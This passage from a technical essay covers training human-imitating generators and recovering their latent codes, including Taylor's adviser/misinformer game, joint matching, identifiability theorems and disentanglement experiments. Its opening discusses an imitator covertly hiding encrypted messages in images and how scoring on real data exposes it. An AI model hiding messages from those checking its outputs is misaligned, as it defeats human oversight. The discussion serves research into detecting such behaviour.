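Scoring the imitator on a person's real answers avoids this problem. Suppose only one in a million patterns of low-order bits is a valid encrypted message. A generator that always hides a message gives zero probability to nearly every picture a person would make, so it scores very badly without anyone having to detect the message. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* calls this "retrodiction" and counts variational autoencoders as an example. It also lists two drawbacks. Behaviour that is efficient to imitate may not be efficient to score. The score also doesn't make it obvious when the model is doing badly in absolute terms, whereas if a person always solves Sudoku puzzles, a discriminator can use that fact and check whether the imitator's solutions are correct.

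Taylor had described a method of this kind in *a possible training procedure for human imitators*. The imitator draws some hidden data, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, and a function turns it into text. To score a person's text, a sampler guesses hidden data that would have produced it. Dividing the imitator's probability for each guess by the sampler's, then averaging the results, gives an estimate of the text's probability. A commenter replied that this looked a lot like a variational autoencoder, and asked whether the method might be unable to learn some distributions that the model should be able to produce. Taylor thought the method was easier than predicting the text bit by bit but possibly still harder than adversarial training.

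The worry about hard-to-judge outputs persisted after these proposals. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model that predicts what cameras will record. The model may contain the information that someone has tampered with a camera, even though the predicted recording looks fine. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research would have to be trained on hard-to-supervise tasks, and that the leading approaches to such training face new difficulties in alignment research.

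### A game with an adviser and a misinformer

If judging outputs is not enough, the discriminator could also inspect the generator's internal computation, but this would make its task trivial. It could check whether the computation leads to the answer it is judging, and if so, conclude that the answer came from the generator. In 2016, Taylor proposed a game with four trained agents that was meant to give the discriminator the benefits of inspection without revealing where the answer came from.

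1. The game shows a question and an answer to a critic, which has to guess the source. The answer comes either from a person or from an agent called the actor, which makes random choices on the way to it.
2. An adviser and a misinformer both know the true source and have access to the actor's internal state. The critic can communicate with both but doesn't know which is which.
3. The adviser scores when the critic guesses correctly, and the misinformer scores when it guesses wrongly.
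4. If the actor has plagiarised where a person would not have, the adviser can report the copied passages and their source. The critic can verify the report, so the misinformer can't discredit it.
5. The adviser can also submit a full trace of the actor's computation, including its random choices. The critic can rerun the computation to check that it gives the answer.

The difficulty comes in the last step. If valid traces appeared only with the actor's answers, the critic could always identify the actor by looking for one. To prevent this, the misinformer has to produce valid traces for the person's answers too, by inventing random choices that would have led the actor to give exactly those answers. It can do this only if the actor's computation is reversible.

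Suppose a person publishes products of two large secret primes, and the actor does the same thing in the same way. The adviser can submit the two primes behind any of the actor's products, but the misinformer would have to factor the person's products to find theirs. It could factor 10403 into 101 and 103, but with primes of several hundred digits it has no trace to offer. The critic therefore always guesses correctly, and the actor loses even though its imitation is perfect.

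The invented traces must also have the right probabilities. Suppose the actor squares a random number and the misinformer always gives the positive root as the code, so it explains every 4 with 2. A trace containing −2 can then only have come from the actor. Half of the actor's answers have a negative code, so a critic that sees equal numbers of answers from each source can be right 75% of the time. If the misinformer instead chooses the sign by tossing a coin, the critic can be right only 50% of the time.

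### An encoder does the misinformer's job

Taylor wasn't sure the game differed much from a variational autoencoder. The game is even closer to joint matching, and the parts of the two correspond.

| Taylor's game | Joint matching |
|---|---|
| Answer from a person | Real image x |
| Actor | Generator G |
| Actor's answer with its trace | Generator pair (G(z), z) |
| Misinformer's invented trace | Encoder's code E(x) |
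| Person's answer with the invented trace | Encoder pair (x, E(x)) |
| Critic | Discriminator of pairs |

A trace records the intermediate steps as well as the code, but anyone who has the actor's program and its random choices can recompute those steps, so the random choices are enough. Joint matching has no counterpart to the adviser because it automatically gives the discriminator the generator's code.

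Like the misinformer, the encoder starts from a data point that the generator didn't make and has to find random choices from which the generator could have made it. Adding an encoder to an adversarial model therefore brings back the limit that Taylor and colleagues thought adversarial models escaped. An ordinary adversarial network whose generator perfectly imitates the person with the secret primes reaches the minimum loss of −1.386. In joint matching, the discriminator also receives the two primes and can multiply them to check whether they give the product. The loss then depends on the encoder's accuracy exactly as in the coin example, so even with a perfect generator, an encoder that finds the right primes one time in a hundred gives a loss of −0.056, close to the worst possible value of 0.

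This requires a discriminator that can carry out the check. A discriminator can easily multiply two numbers, but one of ordinary size may be unable to rerun a large image generator. Training may then produce an irreversible generator and an encoder whose codes are wrong, without the discriminator detecting the error. This would be similar to Arora and colleagues' result, in which the codes are essentially noise. Alternatively, we can train the generator without an encoder and fit a latent regressor afterwards. The generator can then use any computation during training, but the regressor has to invert whatever training produced. None of these methods both leaves the generator unrestricted and guarantees that we can recover its codes.

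An adversarial generator without an encoder can compute "any algorithm", but training may not find a given one. *Learning to Impersonate* proves that an efficient learner can learn to impersonate every efficient party only if one-way functions do not exist. So if they do exist, some generators are irreversible and some behaviour cannot be learned efficiently by observing it.

### Replies and what they cost

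One reply is that inference doesn't need an inverse, because a posterior exists for any output the generator can produce. This fully handles cases where several codes produce the same output, as the squaring example shows. But the posterior may cover a large set of possible codes, which is less useful as an explanation than a single code, and it may be impractical to compute.

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, proved that this computational difficulty arises for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Such a model can also fill in an image from partial measurements, which means sampling from the posterior over whole images given the measured part. The proof starts from random bits s paired with f(s), where f is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to invert. Sampling a pair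 is easy because it only requires drawing s and computing f(s), but finding a matching s from f(s) alone requires inverting f. The harder part of the proof is encoding f(s) so that a neural network of modest size can still model the distribution well, which rules out a poor model as the source of the difficulty.

Rejection sampling would give accurate results, but it generates complete samples until one agrees with the measurements, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better in general if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. Under that assumption, the theorem rules out a method that is fast and correct for every generator a network can represent. The distributions they prove hard are artificial, and the theorem doesn't imply that distributions of face or cat images are hard.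 They acknowledge that existing approximate methods give promising results on real tasks.

Training the encoder and generator together may also avoid generators that are hard to reverse, because the generator can change to suit the encoder, as in a variational autoencoder. This is plausible for images, where there may be many ways to draw the same face, but it can also change what the model produces. A generator for the secret-primes task could draw a random number of the right length and discard it if it was prime or had a small factor. The code would be the number itself, so encoding would be trivial. But many of the results would have three or more prime factors, and no known efficient test would reveal this for large numbers. Joint training could therefore replace a correct, irreversible generator with an incorrect, reversible one without any practical discriminator detecting the difference.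 Joint training also can't help explain a generator that already exists, because it changes the generator.

Taylor and colleagues ask whether adding the right information could make an irreversible task reversible. In the prime example, it could. If the output includes 101 along with 10403, one division gives 103, and this remains easy for primes of any practical length. In the extreme case, a generator could output all of its random choices, and inverting it would only require reading them. But the training data must contain the extra information too. If people publish only the products, an encoder that has to fill in the missing primes faces the original factoring problem. Someone would have to collect new data in which people record how they reached their answers, and this wouldn't work for secret primes, because publishing one would reveal the other.

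A related idea, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is to train a system to output a report along with each action. If the system writes a story, the report could list the works the story copies from or refers to. This requires much less than a full record of random choices, but someone has to decide what a report may contain. A format designed to detect plagiarism would not reveal a message hidden in a picture, and Taylor and colleagues did not know what format would be open-ended enough to cover offences nobody had thought of.

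## The view that a recovered code need not be a concept

A code may make no sense to a person even if the generator never merges two codes, its inverse is easy to compute, and an encoder has learned that inverse perfectly. Many other generators produce exactly the same images from exactly the same prior. Each has its own perfect encoder, and a given number in the code controls something different in each generator. The images alone therefore give no reason to prefer the generator whose numbers stand for things like smiling and hair length.

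### What identifiability means

A statistical model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses will determine it. But suppose a programmer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve and counting it as heads when it is above zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. No number of tosses can distinguish these cases, and neither can a better estimation method, because the problem is in the model.

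For an image generator, the data are the images, and the unknowns are the generator and the codes behind the images. Researchers usually don't require exact recovery. They accept a code that reorders the factors, flips their signs or stretches each one separately, because none of these changes mixes the factors.

### Rotating the code by 45 degrees

Take a generator of faces with two numbers in its code, z₁ for smiling and z₂ for hair length, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Define a new code by rotating the old one by 45 degrees:

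w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The prior probability of a code depends only on z₁² + z₂², its squared distance from the centre. Rotation doesn't change that distance, so the rotated code w has the same prior as z. A second generator that rotates w back to z and then runs the original generator therefore produces the same distribution of images. Rotating the original encoder's output by 45 degrees gives a perfect encoder for the second generator.

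A face with a broad smile and hair of average length has z = (2, 0), which becomes w = (1.41, 1.41). Raising w₁ by one unit increases the smile by 0.71 and decreases hair length by 0.71, while raising w₂ by one unit increases both by 0.71, so neither number controls only the smile. Joint matching reaches its minimum loss with either generator and its encoder, as it did with either pairing in the two-image toy problem.

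Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use the same argument to show that a variational autoencoder with the usual prior is not identifiable. A good fit to the data guarantees only that the distribution of images is right.

A plain rotation is a mild problem for interpretability. Smiling is still a straight direction in the new code, halfway between the axes, and a researcher would find it by averaging and subtracting codes, as Radford and colleagues did. The second generator also computes z in its first step, so a researcher who looked at its activations would find smiling on its own axis.

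Other changes make the codes even harder to interpret. Suppose we rotate each code by 45 degrees for every unit of its distance from the centre. Every code stays at the same distance, so the prior is again unchanged. The face with z = (1, 0) moves to (0.71, 0.71), and the one with z = (2, 0) moves to (0, 2). Faces with increasingly broad smiles now lie along a spiral, so no single direction represents smiling. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes a general family of such transformations, which mix the coordinates of a smooth distribution without changing it.

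### Independent coordinates are not enough

When the generator is linear, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover independent factors from their mixture as long as at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain this with the central limit theorem. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian combinations of the data are the original factors. Engineers use ICA to separate signals mixed together in a recording.

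Nonlinear generators don't allow this. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) proved that if the generator can be any nonlinear function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ in more than order and scale. A construction that Darmois published in the 1950s shows why. Given people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are evenly spread at every height, so they are independent of height, and a person's height and percentile together still determine their weight. Starting from weight and computing the percentile of height gives a different pair of independent numbers, and starting from any mixture of the two gives yet another. All of these pairs describe the data completely, so we can't use independence to determine which pair produced it.

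Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about disentanglement, the aim of having each number in the code follow one factor of the data. For any prior whose coordinates are independent, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the prior unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. For example, if two coordinates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can convert each to a bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back, which turns (0.9, 0.5) into (0.82, 0.82). A generator that uses the old code and one that uses the new code can produce the same distribution of images, so a method that learns only from images can't distinguish them and must fail to disentangle at least one.

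Locatello and colleagues conclude that successful disentanglement depends on assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state these assumptions. They don't conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that narrows down the options.

### The large experiment on disentanglement

Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder, six settings of each variant's main parameter, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images with known factors. They compared each model's code with those factors using six scores, one of which measures how much more information the best coordinate gives about a factor than the second-best does.

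The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

Some models separated the factors well, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify those models without knowing the factors. Reconstruction error and the variational lower bound were not dependable guides. The researchers also chose the best setting on one set of images, used it on another, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well 59.3% of the time when the score stayed the same and 54.9% when the score changed too, compared with about half for a random choice. Even with the same images and the same score, it did at least as well only 80.7% of the time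 when the seed was new.

The study used toy-like images and tested only variational autoencoders, so the percentages may not carry over to large modern generators. It also did not test whether people could interpret the codes. But the selection problem is likely to carry over, because a researcher interpreting an unfamiliar model usually has no list of true factors to score it against.

### Side information can rule out the wrong codes

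Suppose our photographs come from two equally large groups. In holiday snapshots, smiling has a variance of 4 and hair length a variance of 1. In pictures from a decade when hair length varied widely, the variances are swapped. Smiling and hair length are independent within each group, but the rotated numbers w₁ and w₂ are correlated. In the snapshots, their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and each has a variance of 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. In the other group it is −0.6. These correlations cancel when we pool the photographs, so we can reject the rotated code only if we know which group each photograph came from.

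Time works in a similar way. If we photograph people twice, an hour apart, their hair length will be the same and their smiles may be unrelated. If the smiles are unrelated, w₁ of the rotated code in one picture has a correlation of −0.5 with w₂ in the other, although w₁ and w₂ are uncorrelated within a single picture.

Khemakhem and colleagues built this idea into a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on an observed side variable u, such as a time or a class label. The prior becomes p(z|u), and the coordinates are independent once u is known. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for a simpler case. In each group, the log-probability of an image is a sum of one term per factor plus a term for how much the generator stretches space around that image. The stretching term is the same in every group. Subtracting one group from another therefore removes it, and if two different codes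 z and w fit all the groups, they must satisfy

Σ αᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ) = Σ α̃ᵢ q̃ᵢ(wᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the function of the factor whose weight differs between groups (the square, if the variances differ), and αᵢ is the size of the difference. Each extra group gives another equation of this kind. With enough equations, we can solve for the functions of w, and each is a linear combination of the functions of z. Under further conditions, the functions of w are the functions of z, possibly in a different order.

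Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem requires nk + 1 suitably different values of u, where n is the number of coordinates and k is the number of parameters that can change in each coordinate's distribution. If means and variances both change, a code of ten numbers needs 21 values of u, and a code of 512 numbers needs 1,025. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) treats this count as the special case in which every factor affects every observed variable, and uses sparser connections as a further source of constraints.

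The rotation still goes undetected if the groups differ only in the means of Gaussian factors, because the covariance in the example is then (1 − 1)/2 = 0 in every group. Interventions can also fail to reveal a rotation if they miss some of the factors. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a case where none of the available datasets changes the distribution of the last two factors. If these are Gaussian with equal variance, rotating them doesn't change the distribution of any dataset.

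On artificial data with five factors and 40 groups, Khemakhem and colleagues' model recovered codes with an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two disentangling variants failed. This data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design. Photographs of faces probably don't:

- The generator must be injective, but two people whose hats hide different hair can look identical.
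- The side variable has to shift the distribution of every factor. A label for "smiling" would probably do little to the lighting.
- The factors must be independent within each group. Hair length and beards are not, unless the groups separate men from women.
- The guarantee for training assumes unlimited data and an encoder that can express the exact posterior, which measured encoders fall short of.

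Text is a harder case still. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result covered discrete data, but they found an error in the proof after publication and withdrew the claim, although their experiments still suggest that something similar may be true. (A theorem for sparse autoencoders, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also needed a stronger assumption after its authors checked the proof by computer.)

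### Restricting the generator

Instead of using side information, we can rule out some of the generators. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proposes that the changes each factor makes to the data should be perpendicular to those made by the other factors. Let a be the change in the pixels when a person smiles slightly more, and b the change when their hair is slightly longer, with a and b perpendicular. In the rotated generator, the two changes are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2, and their dot product is (|a|² − |b|²)/2. If smiling changes the image by 3 units and hair by 1, the dot product is 4, so the rotated generator breaks the rule. But if the two effects are equally large, the dot product is zero and the rotated generator satisfies the rule too. This is why *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) requires at least one non-Gaussian factor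 to exclude rotations when the generator preserves angles.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) goes further and treats perpendicular effects as part of what makes something a concept. It assumes that the generator is smooth and invertible, that factors have no joint effect that is invisible when each one varies alone, and that every combination of factor values can occur. It doesn't require the factors to be independent, because hair length and gender are correlated but clearly different concepts.

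They explain the last condition with a ball on a rectangular field. We could describe its position by two coordinates along the sides, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point. Every pair of side coordinates is a place on the field, but some pairs of distance and angle lie outside it, so the condition favours the side coordinates. On the bend of a running track, the same condition would favour distance from the centre and angle, which roughly match a runner's description of the lane and how far round the bend they are. In both cases the condition favours a description that people find natural, without using any labels.

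Faces fit less well. A bald head has no hair colour, so hair length and hair colour don't combine freely. Smiling and opening the mouth change many of the same pixels, and we have no reason to expect the two changes to be perpendicular, although people easily tell them apart.

Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, though they present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues proved that disentanglement needs some assumption about the model and the data, and perpendicularity is one such assumption. Simon and colleagues' experiments, which penalise generators for breaking the perpendicularity rule, recover known factors reliably. Simon and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that ordinary variational autoencoders implicitly favour perpendicular effects, which would help explain why some of them separate factors on simple images.

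Sparsity, where each factor affects only a few observed variables, is another restriction that can single out a code, though it may not separate every coordinate within it. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves identifiability for groups of coordinates. A theorem of this kind might separate an object's position from its colour but leave open which two numbers describe the position.

### Getting the same code on every run

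A code that changes with the random seed is hard to take seriously as an explanation. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often run together. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run gives the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that really produced the data. (Locatello is one of the authors.)

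Statistical identifiability needs weaker assumptions. Earlier work showed that language models trained perfectly on unlimited data end up with the same activations in their second-to-last layer, up to a linear transformation. Nelson and colleagues extend this to the inner layers of a broad class of networks. They show that the inner activations from two training runs approximately match up to a rotation, and match more closely when the later layers distort distances less. Linear ICA can then remove most of the rotation. They concede that the assumed limit on distortion is hard to test.

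Structural identifiability requires perfect reconstruction and a similar limit on the process that produced the data. Photographs can violate this limit because the same change in a factor can change the image by very different amounts. For example, lengthening dark hair changes the pixels a lot against a white wall but hardly at all against a black one.

The practical results are still encouraging. An ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA was competitive with some of the best disentanglement methods on synthetic benchmarks. In a large model of cell microscopy images, linear ICA separated biological differences from differences between laboratory batches, and the model then generalised better to new data. The microscopy result is stronger evidence than another synthetic benchmark would be, because real cell images are not constructed to satisfy a theorem's assumptions.

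There are now theorems for language models too. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proves that a model's activations are a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of hidden concepts given the text. One condition is that the text almost completely determines the concepts. The language of a long document might meet this condition, but whether a one-line remark is sarcastic would not.

### Identifying a variable and naming it

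Even when a structural theorem's assumptions are true, the theorem doesn't tell us what the recovered variable represents. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) proves that, under its conditions, hidden concepts in text are identifiable "up to a component-wise relabeling" of their states. We might learn that a concept has three states and which texts share a state, but someone still has to read those texts to work out what they have in common, and they may find nothing they have a word for.

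A name is also useful only if the variable keeps its meaning across inputs. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, look for a hidden variable that represents the strategy a model uses to solve a problem. They point out that such a variable could separate the strategies within each problem even if its values changed meaning between problems. The same value might represent proof by induction on one problem and proof by contradiction on another.

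Conversely, people can name a concept in a code that isn't identifiable. In the rotated code, a few dozen photographs labelled "smiling" or "not smiling" would be enough to find the smiling direction. Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018), in *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, developed a method that could in principle also handle the spiral. They take a trained model's code and use labels for a small part of the data to learn an invertible nonlinear transformation, so that the new code has a simple linear relationship to the labels. Because the transformation is invertible, it preserves the original code and its reconstructions. On handwritten digits, with labels for the digit and stroke thickness, they could change the digit while holding the thickness coordinate fixed.

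They define interpretability as "a simple relationship to something we can understand", and in their method that something comes from the labels. The method can therefore show where a model represents stroke thickness, but it won't find a concept that nobody has labeled.

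## Does joint matching recover the code in practice?

Under the inversion theorem, encoding a photograph and running the generator on the resulting code should return the same photograph. No trained model does this perfectly, so the practical questions are how the copies differ from the originals and whether joint matching finds better codes than fitting an encoder to a generator that has already been trained.

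### What the reconstructions looked like

Dumoulin and colleagues trained ALI on photographs of house numbers, celebrity faces, and small pictures of objects from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They then encoded photographs from outside the training set and generated images from the codes. The reconstructions were as crisp as the model's other images but often inaccurate. Objects changed position, colour or style, and in extreme cases became different objects. When variational autoencoders fail, they usually produce a blurred picture of the right object.

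The reconstructions were less faithful on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are arguably more complex. Dumoulin and colleagues took the errors as a sign of underfitting, meaning that the networks had not captured the data well enough. They also conjectured that an underfitted code leaves out the less interesting details of a picture and keeps the rest. That would suit interpretability, but a code that loses the object's identity leaves out something important.

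In another test, they encoded two faces and generated images from codes on the straight line between them. The faces in between looked believable, which is evidence that the generator had not just memorised its training faces. It is weaker evidence about the encoder, because a good generator should give believable transitions between any two codes, even if the encoder inferred the wrong ones.

### Training the encoder with the generator or separately

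The ALI paper also reports a toy experiment on whether an encoder should learn alongside the generator. The data were points on a plane in 25 well-separated clusters. ALI and an ordinary adversarial network were each trained ten times with random settings. Each trained model then generated 10,000 points, and a cluster counted as covered if at least one point belonged to it. ALI covered 13.4 ± 5.8 clusters and the ordinary network 10.4 ± 9.2. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the difference of 3 clusters has a standard error of about 3.4, so these runs don't show that ALI covers more. However, ALI's worst run covered 8 clusters, compared with 1 for the ordinary network's worst run.

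They then took the best model of each type and fitted two encoders to the ordinary network. One was a latent regressor, and the other was trained against a discriminator of pairs with the generator frozen. Both matched the prior less closely than ALI's encoder, the regressor least closely, and both separated the clusters less cleanly in the space of codes. But the ordinary network never covered more than 22 clusters, whereas ALI's best run covered all 25. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from the generator, since no encoder can find a code for a cluster that the generator doesn't produce. A variational autoencoder covered every cluster and reconstructed points very well, but it also generated points in the empty space between clusters.

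Donahue and colleagues compared BiGAN with a latent regressor on real images. On handwritten digits, they gave each test digit the label of the training digit with the most similar encoding. They also trained models on ImageNet without labels, then used the learned layers as the starting point for a classifier on PASCAL VOC, where the task is to identify which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contains. The PASCAL scores are mean average precision, out of 100.

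| Source of the features | Digits, accuracy (%) | PASCAL VOC, only the last layer trained | PASCAL VOC, all layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGAN encoder | 97.39 | 37.5 | 58.9 |
| Latent regressor, fitted afterwards | 97.44 | 36.9 | 57.1 |
| Latent regressor, trained during adversarial training | 97.13 | 37.1 | 56.5 |
| Discriminator of an ordinary adversarial network | 97.30 | 30.7 | 56.4 |
| Autoencoder with squared error | 97.58 | 24.8 | 53.8 |
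| Network trained on ImageNet labels | – | 77.0 | 78.3 |

A latent regressor trains only on generated images. This shouldn't matter for digits, because the generated digits were nearly indistinguishable from real ones, and the latent regressor and BiGAN tied on them. ImageNet generators of the time were far from perfect, so BiGAN should have had an advantage there. With all layers tuned, it led the latent regressor by only 1.8 points and trailed the network trained on labels by 19.4. Donahue and colleagues give one score per method, with no spread across runs, so some of the lead may be due to chance. A version of BiGAN whose encoder received larger images scored 60.1.

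The PASCAL scores are also weak evidence about the code, because the classifier used the encoder's convolutional layers and not its final output. Dumoulin and colleagues ran a similar test on images of house numbers. A classifier trained on 1,000 labeled images had an error of 19.14% with their encoder's features, against 22.18% with features from an ordinary network's discriminator. But their features combined the code with three of the encoder's hidden layers, and hidden layers can be useful even if the encoder's final output is a poor estimate of the code.

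Two years later, the simpler method did better in a larger comparison of reconstructions. In *An Empirical Study of Generative Models with Encoders*, Rubenstein, Li and Roblek (2018) trained BiGAN and several alternatives on CIFAR-10, celebrity faces, ImageNet and frames from the cartoon *The Flintstones*. They measured how realistic the generated images and the reconstructions were, and how much each reconstruction resembled its original. They judged resemblance by comparing a pretrained image classifier's activations for the two images, because pixel differences often don't match human judgement.

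The simplest alternative, a latent regressor trained with squared error on the code, beat BiGAN on all three measures on every dataset except ImageNet. It was also easier to train, since BiGAN's results depended heavily on the optimiser's settings. Rubenstein and colleagues called the result somewhat surprising.

Better generators may be part of the explanation. Adversarial training had become more stable by 2018, so a regressor's training images were closer to real ones than in 2016. The ImageNet exception fits this account, but the result on *The Flintstones* doesn't. None of the models generated those frames well, so the regressor should have done poorly, yet BiGAN did worse than all the alternatives. The study compared only images and reconstructions, so it didn't show whether one method's codes were more meaningful.

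### Matched pairs with an empty code

Underfitting is one possible reason for unfaithful reconstructions. Another, Li and colleagues argue, is that the objective itself permits them, and the coin example shows how. In the earlier version, the generator always turned the code 0 into image a and the code 1 into image b. In this version, the generator chooses at random, following that rule with probability δ and doing the opposite with probability 1 − δ. The encoder also chooses at random, turning a into 0 and b into 1 with probability δ and doing the opposite with probability 1 − δ.

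If δ is ½, the generator's image doesn't depend on its code, and the encoder's code doesn't depend on its image. The pairs (a, 0), (a, 1), (b, 0) and (b, 1) then each have probability ¼ under both the generator and the encoder. The two distributions match exactly and the loss is at its minimum, although the code contains no information about the image.

The same is true of the loss for every other value of δ. The table also shows the probability that encoding an image and then running the generator on the resulting code returns the same image, which is δ² + (1 − δ)². The table's other quantity is the conditional entropy of the image given the code, which measures how uncertain the image remains once we know the code.

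| δ | Image returns unchanged | Conditional entropy | Joint-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | −1.386 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.325 | −1.386 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 | −1.386 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | −1.386 |

This doesn't contradict the inversion theorem, which assumes that both networks are deterministic. The more general result, that the encoder gives the true posterior, still holds. When the generator ignores its code, both codes are equally likely given any image. The encoder correctly assigns them equal probability, but its output then contains no information about the image.

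Li and colleagues tried different combinations of mappings on toy data and found that models with deterministic mappings tended to generate better but reconstruct worse. We might have expected them to reconstruct better, since the theorem covers deterministic networks. Li and colleagues suggest that a deterministic network is hard to fit to the required distribution, so training stops well short of the optimum where the theorem would apply.

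### What a limited discriminator can miss

Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved that joint matching with a bounded discriminator can fail to rule out codes that are essentially noise. A made-up example shows how this can happen even with a deterministic generator.

Suppose every photograph has a strip of random pixels along its bottom edge, and these pixels have the same distribution as the prior. The encoder outputs the strip as the code. The generator stores a million photographs. Given a code, it picks one of them by an arbitrary scrambling rule, then writes the code into the strip.

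In both kinds of pair, the picture looks real, the code looks like a draw from the prior, and the strip agrees with the code. The only difference is that the generator always pairs a given code with the same photograph, whereas a real photograph can appear with any strip. To detect this, the discriminator would have to store the album or work out the scrambling rule, and a network of modest size can't do either. The objective is therefore close to its optimum even though the code doesn't describe what the photograph shows.

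This failure is also easy to miss if the encoder is tested only on generated images, because it returns exactly the code that produced each one. When it encodes a real photograph, however, the generator turns the resulting code into an unrelated photograph with the same strip. A test of recovery therefore has to include real photographs, even though their true codes are unknown.

Arora and colleagues showed that the objective allows bad solutions, but this doesn't imply that training will find them. ALI's reconstructions usually shared some features with their originals, so its codes were not pure noise.

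### Variational autoencoders can ignore the code too

Variational autoencoders have the same weakness. In the coin example, an informative code gives a perfect reconstruction term, log 1 = 0, but the divergence from the prior is log 2 = 0.693, because the encoder puts all its probability on one code value while the prior is even. The lower bound is then −0.693. If the encoder's output doesn't depend on the data and the decoder's output doesn't depend on the code, the reconstruction term falls to log ½ = −0.693, but the divergence is zero. The lower bound is the same, so maximising it can lead to either solution.

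Zhao, Song and Ermon (2019) explain in *InfoVAE* when this happens with real data. Maximising the lower bound amounts to minimising the sum of two divergences, one between the data and the generated data, and the other between the encoder's output and the true posterior. A generator flexible enough to produce the whole data distribution from any single code makes the first divergence zero. The posterior then equals the prior, so an encoder that outputs the prior for every image makes the second zero too. Researchers had observed this with generators that produce an image pixel by pixel, each pixel depending on those before it.

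Maximizing the lower bound can also lead to wrong inference when the code is informative. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a dataset of two points, −1 and 1. As the encoder pushes the two codes towards plus and minus infinity and narrows its distribution around each, the generator can place ever sharper peaks on the two points. The lower bound then grows without limit, but so does the gap between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. A small network trained on these two points pushed its codes away from zero, consistent with the proof.

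In *The Information Autoencoding Family*, Zhao and colleagues put variational autoencoders and ALI in one framework. Both methods compare the same two joint distributions, the first with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the second with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Neither objective rewards or penalises mutual information, which measures how much the code and the image reveal about each other, so the learned code can be highly informative, slightly informative or empty. β-VAE, a variant meant to disentangle factors, puts extra weight on the divergence from the prior. When that weight is above 1, its objective penalises mutual information.

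### Adding a preference for informative codes

To fix this, *InfoVAE* adds a term that rewards mutual information and increases the weight on matching the prior. On the two-point dataset, a large weight on matching the prior kept the codes from drifting away.

Li and colleagues make the equivalent change to joint matching by adding the conditional entropy of the image given the code to the loss. They call the resulting method ALICE. In the coin example, the total loss is then −0.693 when the code is empty, −1.061 when δ is 0.9, and −1.386 when δ is 0 or 1. The loss is now lower when the code is informative, but it is the same for the original pairing and the swapped one, so choosing between them requires some examples with known codes.

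Conditional entropy is hard to compute for images, so they use an upper bound:

L_cycle = −E[ log p(x|z) ], with x a real image and z drawn from the encoder

This is the reconstruction term of a variational autoencoder with its sign reversed. It exceeds the conditional entropy by a divergence that is zero when the joint distributions match. In practice it often becomes a squared pixel error, which tends to blur images, so Li and colleagues also tried an adversarial version. An extra discriminator learns to distinguish a photograph paired with itself from a photograph paired with its reconstruction. The pairing is essential because when a discriminator judged photographs and reconstructions separately, the model turned pictures of cars into realistic pictures of other cars.

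The ALICE paper compared ALICE, ALI and a denoising autoencoder on points in five clusters, training each method with 576 combinations of settings. It scored samples on how plausible and varied they were, and the true data scored 4.977. ALICE scored above 4.5 in 77% of runs, while ALI's scores varied widely. Even the ALI model with the best samples often reconstructed a point in the wrong cluster, as we would expect if the code had lost the information about which cluster the point came from. The denoising autoencoder had the smallest reconstruction error but generated the worst samples. On faces, ALICE's reconstructions were more faithful than ALI's.

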